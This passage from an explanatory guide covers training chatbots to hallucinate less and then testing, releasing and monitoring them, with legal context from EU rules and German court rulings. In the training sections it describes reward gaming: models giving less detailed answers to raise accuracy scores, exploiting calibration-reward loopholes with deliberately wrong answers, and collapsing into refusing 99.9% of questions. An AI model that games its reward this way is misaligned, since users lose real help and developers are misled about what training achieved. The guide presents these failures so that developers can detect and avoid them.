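2. Write a target reply for each question. If the model was usually right, the target is the correct answer, and if it was usually wrong, the target is "I don't know".
3. Train the model to reproduce the targets.
4. Test it on new questions, including plenty that it could answer before.

The targets should come from the model that the developer will train. Targets based on a weaker model's mistakes would teach a stronger one to deny knowing things it knows. Even with the right targets, the model may learn to abstain on certain subjects or wordings, whether or not it knows the answer.

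*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tried this on a search agent, a model that runs its own searches before answering. Here are its average results on three benchmarks, converted to counts per 1,000 questions:

| Refusals among the training examples | Right | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 530 | 470 | 0 |
| 10% | 525 | 366 | 109 |
| 20% | 512 | 357 | 131 |

The share of answers that were right rose from 53% to about 59%, but only because the model answered fewer questions. It answered no more questions correctly than before. The first 10% of refusals removed 104 wrong answers and only 5 right ones. Going from 10% to 20% removed only 9 more wrong answers and another 13 right ones, although differences this small may be due to chance. Most of the wrong answers remained, because the original model was wrong 47% of the time and fine-tuning never got it to refuse more than about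 13% of the questions.

### Preference training on fact-checked answers

Long answers are rarely all right or all wrong, so developers often train on comparisons instead. The model writes two answers to the same question, a program splits both into claims and checks them, and the answer with the smaller share of false claims becomes the preferred one. After collecting thousands of such pairs, the developer trains the model to favour the preferred answers. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity for each pair:

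loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become since training began. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the better and worse answers' gains into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss depends only on this difference, so training can reduce the loss by making the worse answer less probable without making the better one more probable.

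In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues used this method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The resulting model's rate of factual errors was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 at the same size.

This kind of training can teach a model to score well without giving better answers. If the reward depends only on the share of claims that are true, a reply with one safe claim scores higher than a helpful reply with 19 true claims and one false one. In 2025, Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta found that using such a reward made answers less detailed or less relevant, so they changed it to include detail and relevance as well as accuracy. On six benchmarks of long answers, their model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, then had a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower on average, with 23% more detail. The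 model probably got better at choosing which facts to include from those it had already learned, rather than learning many new ones, since the training was not designed to teach them.

A preference between two whole answers also doesn't show which sentence was wrong. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes RLFH, a method that turns the fact-checking verdict on each statement into a separate reward. The shop's chatbot could then lose points for promising free postage without losing them for the correct deadline in the same reply. The reward is still only as accurate as the fact-checking, so if the checker marks a common myth as true, training will teach the model to repeat it.

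### Rewards for right, wrong and abstained answers

In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When answers can be checked, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Like right-or-wrong benchmarks, this reward encourages guessing, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. *KARL* (2026) adds that such training tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

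In 2025, Linxin Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, and rewarding the model for recognising them, restored much of this tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

*TruthRL* (2025) changes the reward itself, to 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses a training method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and every attempt is compared with the group's average. Attempts that score above the average become more probable. The table shows how far each kind of attempt would be above or below the average in three invented groups of eight. (GRPO also rescales these numbers, which does not change their signs.)

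| Eight attempts at one question | Average reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 right, 3 abstained, 5 wrong | −0.625 | | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 2 right, 3 abstained, 3 wrong | −0.125 | +1.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 5 right, 2 abstained, 1 wrong | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Training pushes the model towards abstaining on questions it never gets right and away from abstaining on questions it usually gets right. With the usual reward, all eight attempts at a question it never gets right would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. When some attempts are right, the usual reward would penalise abstaining as much as a wrong answer. In the *TruthRL* experiments, the abstention rate rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another, so the model was not simply becoming more cautious about everything.

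Fixed rewards suit only one level of risk. *TIAR* describes a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and the model earns 2*t* − 1 points for abstaining. Like a stated penalty for wrong answers, this makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. At a risk level of 0.75, abstaining earns 0.5 points, which is what an answer with a 75% chance of being right earns on average. The shop could set a high level for refunds and a low one for gift ideas.

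Rewarding a model for abstaining can also teach it to refuse almost every question. When *To Answer or to Abstain* trained its search agent by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led it to refuse 99.9% of the time. An untrained agent probably gets so few answers right that refusing is the easiest way to get any reward. Once all eight attempts at a question are refusals, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and training no longer pushes the model towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse in training that penalises errors. A developer who tracked only false answers would see them fall almost to zero and might think the training had worked.

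### Rewards for calibration

A developer can teach the model to state how likely it is to be right, instead of teaching it when to abstain, and let each company decide how to use the number. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

The usual reward for this is based on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

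Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives three answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale items have a 14-day limit | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| The shop pays the return postage | 80% | Wrong | 0.64 |
| The shop closes at six | 60% | Right | 0.16 |

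The Brier score is 0.81 / 3, or 0.27. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 the chatbot would get by always stating a confidence of 50%. If it had stated a confidence of 30% in the claim about postage, the score would have been about 0.09, even though the claim would still have been false.

A reward based only on the Brier score would have a loophole, because a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore combines it with the usual reward for a right answer, in a method called RLCR:

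reward = result − (confidence − result)²

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. On average, it earns 0.2 points if it states 100% confidence, 0.27 if it states 30%, and 0.36 if it states 60%, which is the most it can get. In general, a model that states its true chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

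Not every measure of calibration has this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty's upper limit of 1 matters. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Under that penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would expect to score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 by answering honestly, but it could score 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

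*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) measured the effect of a reward based on the Brier score on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model trained on two sets of trivia questions and was tested on trivia and on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, which it had not trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates wrong answers from right ones.

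| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error, trivia | 42.0 points | 15.7 points |
| AUROC, trivia | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error, mathematics | 32.2 points | 33.3 points |
| AUROC, mathematics | 0.54 | 0.67 |

After training, the model's confidence on trivia went from nearly useless to fairly informative. On mathematics, the model became somewhat better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, but its stated confidence was as far from its actual accuracy as before. A company could use the ranking to decide which mathematical answers to check first, but should not tell users that an answer with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.

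These gains are in calibration, not in how much the model knows or how often it declines to answer, so it can state as many falsehoods as before. Users benefit only if the chatbot shows its confidence or acts on it. The newer *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but also draws on the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. It aims to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy.

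### What developers report about current models

Developers usually publish how much a model has improved but say much less about why. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, attributes the two models' factuality to training methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra. To check this claim, people outside the company would need to know the methods and train comparable models with and without them.

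Outside measurements can at least show how a model improved. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the newer model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 8 points higher, and its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't answer correctly) fell from 60% to 54%. If accuracy rose from 55% to 63%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 27% to 20% of all questions, while abstentions and partial answers together would have barely changed, from 18% to 17%. Other plausible starting points give similar results. This suggests that, on this test, the newer model had learned more facts or was better at recalling them.

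OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* gives a more specific explanation for the August 2026 update, stating that the model makes better use of the sources it finds. OpenAI also reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. This figure does not show how much of the gain came from better use of sources. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run both models with the same search results, and again with no search.

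Shorter answers could also explain some of it. On HealthBench, a different test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's responses averaged 1,514 characters, down from 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol was also significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model at avoiding forbidden gore and sexual content when the outer safeguards were off, though nothing indicates that the factuality training caused this.

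OpenAI published the number of correct claims per response for GPT-5 alongside the error rates, which makes the gains much easier to interpret. The figures come from real ChatGPT prompts with browsing turned on.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
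| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

From o3 to GPT-5-thinking, correct claims fell by about 6%, while wrong claims fell by about 70%, from roughly 1.1 to 0.3 per response. Making fewer claims can explain only a small part of the drop in wrong claims. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-main, correct claims fell by 13% and wrong claims by about 38%, so making fewer claims may have contributed more. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini had a low error rate on SimpleQA because it abstained far more often than o4-mini. These models are old, but newer announcements would be more useful if they included the same three numbers.

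A benchmark's name can also be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. This appears to be the test of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, which OpenAI says Astra was three times less likely to make. Wrongly claiming to have saved a file is a real fault, but the 4.2% does not measure how often Astra gets a date or a law wrong.

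Anthropic's results suggest that Claude Mythos Preview knows more than Claude Opus 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model correctly answered 60.1% of a set of difficult factual questions without search, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. It was unsure about 12.9% and got the remaining 27% wrong. (Correct answers rose by just under half, though the page describes the improvement as nearly a doubling.) The later Claude Fable 5.2 leads on AA-Omniscience because it knows more, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a low hallucination rate there largely because it abstains. Those scores do not show which training methods Anthropic and Google used.

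### Why single facts are hard to repair

Fine-tuning a model on a fact it consistently gets wrong, such as the year of a treaty, can cause other errors. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on mixtures of facts it could already give correctly and facts it could not. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at questions it could previously answer. This is probably because the unfamiliar examples teach the model to give answers that its earlier training does not support. Stopping the fine-tuning early avoided most of this decline, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

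Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact in a model and leave the rest alone. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, the best-known early method, in 2022. To find where a model recalls a fact, they scrambled its internal activity for the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored it piece by piece to see which piece brought back the right answer. The most important pieces were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

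ROME treats part of such a layer as a table *W* that turns a "key" *k*, a list of numbers representing the subject, into a "value" *Wk*, which carries facts about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the method finds a value *v* that produces the answer "Rome" and changes the table so that the tower's key leads to it:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Here *u* is the tower's key, adjusted for how keys usually vary. Multiplying the new table by *k* gives exactly *v*. But the edit also shifts the value of any other key *j*, by (uᵀj / uᵀk) times the shift for *k*. This shift is close to zero for an unrelated subject and can be large for one whose key resembles the tower's, so the model may place other landmarks in Rome too. In 2023, Meng and colleagues published MEMIT, which spreads the changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

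The edit also doesn't update other facts that should change with it. It takes effect when the prompt names the tower, so a model asked to list sights in Rome may leave the tower out. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

Later tests were less favourable still. In 2024, Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that even a single ROME edit could sometimes wreck a model's performance on unrelated tasks. The following year, they found that editing methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time when models had to answer ordinary questions, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Those evaluations had fed the model the correct answer one token at a time as it responded and had cut off its output at the length of the correct answer, so a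 model could pass even if it would have gone on to contradict the edit.

These problems rule out editing the shop's 14-day limit into a model's weights. Customers ask about the limit in hundreds of ways, the related deadlines have to change with it, and the policy may change again next season. It works better to have the chatbot read a correct help page before answering, and staff can fix a mistake in the page within minutes.

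## Checking that a correction worked and deciding on release

After the shop adds the exception for sale items to its returns page, someone can ask about the headphones again and see the right answer within minutes. But the new sentence may also lead the chatbot to refuse returns of full-price items after 14 days, and nobody will notice unless someone asks about those too.

### The retest

To check a correction, the tester should:

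1. Keep a copy of the old system and run both systems on the same questions in the same week, with the same settings, grader and number of runs. Last month's results are a poor baseline, because the model or the search tool may have changed since then.
2. Hide from the graders which system wrote each reply.
3. Run both systems on fresh questions that nobody looked at while working on the correction.
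4. Repeat all the robustness tests, including typos, false premises, pushback and attacks, along with their controls.
5. Read the answers that changed.

Fresh questions show whether the correction works beyond the examples used to develop it. If the error rate falls from 15% to 5% on the old questions but only from 15% to 13% on the fresh ones, customers will probably see an improvement of about 2 percentage points. A developer who uses the fresh questions to choose between corrections needs new questions to test the chosen one.

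The robustness tests matter because correcting one failure can cause another. An instruction not to trust customers' claims about the rules may stop the chatbot from confirming a false 30-day limit, but it may also make the chatbot dismiss a genuine receipt. An update can also make a model worse in areas that seem unrelated to the correction. For example, OpenAI's August 2026 update made a model worse at handling some forbidden content.

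### Comparing answers to the same questions

Suppose the old and new systems answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New system right | New system wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system right | 825 | 25 |
| Old system wrong | 60 | 90 |

The correction repaired 60 answers and broke 25, so accuracy rose from 85% to 88.5%. To judge whether chance could explain the net gain of 35, the tester can ignore the 915 questions on which the result stayed the same. If the correction had no real effect, each of the 85 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this in 1947:

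McNemar's statistic = (repaired − broken)² / (repaired + broken) = 35² / 85 ≈ 14.4

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time, and values of 14.4 or more only about once in 7,000. The gain of 3.5 points has a margin of error of ±1.8 points. If the tester had given each system a different set of 1,000 questions, the margin would have been about ±3.0 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

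When only a few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Five repairs and no new failures would happen by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), and six repairs and no new failures about 3% of the time. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 1,000 questions were really 250 questions in four wordings each, and all four wordings always changed together, the statistic would fall to about 3.6, and the gain could plausibly be due to chance.

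McNemar's statistic gives a wrong closing time and a false promise of a refund the same weight, so somebody has to read the 25 new failures one by one. The tester should first ask each of those questions several more times on both systems, because some answers change between runs. The failures that remain may share a cause. For example, in nine of them the chatbot might tell customers that they can't return faulty headphones after 14 days. Those nine errors could do more harm than the 60 repairs did good, but adding one sentence to the returns page might fix them all.

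The 90 questions that both systems got wrong may also need checking. If the tester counts abstentions as wrong, this group will include any question where the chatbot used to say it didn't know the deadline and now invents one, even though the new answer is worse.

### Setting limits for release

A company should decide how many failures it will accept before it sees the results, because it is tempting to adjust the limits to fit them. One way to set a limit is to start with the cost of each failure:

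limit = acceptable cost per month / (cost of one failure × chances for it to happen per month)

A hypothetical pharmacy's chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month. Each time it needlessly refuses to answer, the customer phones instead, which costs £8 in pharmacist time. If the pharmacy will accept £4,000 a month in such calls, the chatbot can needlessly refuse at most 4,000 / (8 × 10,000), or 5%, of questions. The table uses the same £4,000 monthly limit for each kind of failure and gives a 95% margin of error for each result.

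| Failure | Cost of one | Chances per month | Limit | Test result | Margin of error | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | £40 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% (10 of 2,000) | 0.3% to 0.9% | Pass |
| Over-refusal | £8 | 10,000 | 5% | 4.2% (42 of 1,000) | 3.1% to 5.6% | Test more |
| Right answer made wrong by typos | £40 | 5,000 | 2% | 3.4% (34 of 1,000) | 2.4% to 4.7% | Fail |
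| Successful injection | £10,000 | 400 | 0.1% | 0% (0 of 1,000) | 0% to 0.3% | Test more |

The chatbot passes a limit only if the whole range is below it. The measured over-refusal rate is 4.2%, but the true rate could be above the 5% limit. If the true rate is 4.2%, the pharmacy will need about 2,400 questions to show that it is under the limit. For injections, it will need about 3,000 attempts without a success. For typos, even the bottom of the range is above the limit, so more testing is unlikely to help and the pharmacy has to correct the problem before release.

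The average cost of £40 for a wrong answer combines wrong closing times with wrong doses for children, so the pharmacy needs a separate limit for dangerous answers. Testing alone may not be enough to show that the chatbot meets this limit. Even if none of the 2,000 test answers was dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, or 15 dangerous answers a month. Showing that the rate is below one a year would take about 360,000 answers without a dangerous one. Having the chatbot pass every question about doses to a pharmacist would be much cheaper.

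Retesting after every small change also gives a bad chatbot more chances to pass. If its true error rate is exactly at the limit, it has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing one test by luck, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten, even with new questions each time. The company should base its final decision on one test that it planned in advance.

### Monitoring after release

A chatbot can get worse after release even if the company changes nothing. The supplier may replace the model without changing its name, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. If the supplier offers a dated version that stays the same, the company should use it and retest before moving to the next one. It should also record which version produced each reply.

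To catch silent updates, the company can run a fixed set of perhaps 200 questions every night. Running the set for two weeks before release will show how much the score normally varies, and the company should then do a full retest whenever the score changes by more than that. It should also keep the previous configuration ready to switch back to, although that won't help if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

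Answer keys go out of date when the facts change. If the shop extends its return period for sale items to 21 days but forgets to update the nightly test, a chatbot that gives the new limit will fail and one that repeats the old limit will pass. Each answer in the key should have a review date and a person responsible for it. When the policy changes, staff should update the help page and the key together.

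A fixed set of questions can't reveal problems with questions nobody thought to include, so experts should also check a random sample of real conversations. With a sample of 100 a week, an error rate of 0.5% produces about one error every two weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the experts would find about five errors a week and probably notice the change quickly, but a rise to 1% could go unnoticed for months.

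The company also needs to save the exact text of replies, subject to privacy rules. In a case about Google's AI search features, the Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) noted that the software writes a new answer to every query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an earlier one. Without the reply a customer is complaining about, the company will struggle to find out what caused the problem.

### What a test report must state

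Readers can judge a result only if the report includes:

- The system under test, including the model version, settings, instructions, search tools, filters and test dates.
- The source of the prompts, how the tester selected them, and whether the developers had seen them.
- The denominator of every rate, with the numbers of right, wrong and partial answers and abstentions.
- The grader, and for a judge model, its sensitivity and specificity on these answers.
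- The number of runs per prompt and how the tester combined them.
- The margin of error, and whether it allows for related prompts and the grader's mistakes.
- Known gaps, such as languages, kinds of attachment or attacks that the tester did not try.

The main result can still be short. The shop might write: "In one run on 1,000 questions drawn at random from November's customer emails, the chatbot gave 41 false answers (4.1%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 5.5%) and declined to answer 62. Two staff members graded every reply. We did not test photos or questions in other languages." The full configuration can go in an appendix.

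### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

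The article sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric. Two providers could declare hallucination rates with different denominators, so a buyer still has to ask how each calculated its figure. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make the declarations easier to compare. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

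The EU has also postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not cover the Act's transparency rules, most of which have applied since 2 August 2026.

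The shop's returns chatbot is almost certainly not high-risk, while one that screens job applicants probably is. The pharmacy's chatbot is harder to classify, and its status may depend on whether its advice makes it a medical device. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so a system that only assists users does not automatically count as one if its failure creates no health or safety risk.

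### NIST's voluntary guidance

In July 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its generative AI profile, which is voluntary guidance for companies. The profile lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a system states confidently. It suggests more than 200 actions, such as checking the sources and citations in a system's answers before release and during monitoring. It leaves each organisation to decide how many errors are acceptable.

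Newer documents give more detail about the tests themselves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on making benchmark results valid, transparent and reproducible, with comments open until 31 March 2026. A NIST report from February describes statistical models that NIST says often measure the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques. ANSI (2026) describes NIST's draft four-stage framework for organisations that need to design their own tests.

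A company that follows one of these documents may still have large gaps in its testing. For example, a July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A Munich regional court held Google liable for false AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026), but the ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. Google's summaries had linked two related publishing companies to subscription traps and other scams, partly by mixing them up with unrelated firms. The court issued an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating specific claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages or require every AI Overview to be accurate. The official text is dated 28 May 2026, but the news report *German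 court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) puts the decision on a Friday in June, apparently confusing it with the date of the news.

German law protects search engines from some liability for the pages they list. The court decided that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because they contain new statements. It also found that Google could check those statements against the source pages. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally free its publisher from liability. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

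Google's handling of the complaints also counted against it. When the publishers emailed Google on 2 February, it replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They submitted the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court considered that a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but found that Google had not compared the summary with its sources even after the publishers complained. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, but the court still granted the injunction.

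The ruling is not final. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and that it described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". No appeal decision appears to have come out by early December.

Another German court has already followed the reasoning. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order of 24 September from the regional court in Aachen. Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had declined to act after the doctor complained. The court found that Google would have discovered the error if it had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI. Pfitzer advises companies with chatbots to set up a working process for checking and deleting false statements about people.

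In a case about whether Google had used perfume makers' trademarks, a Berlin court found on 1 June that Google does not control the content of its AI summaries and only provides the technical means to produce them (Beckmann, 2026, *LG Berlin II*). This finding seems to point the other way, but who is responsible for a false statement is a different legal question.

The shop's position is closer to Air Canada's in a 2024 case. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal held that the passenger had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website more than another.
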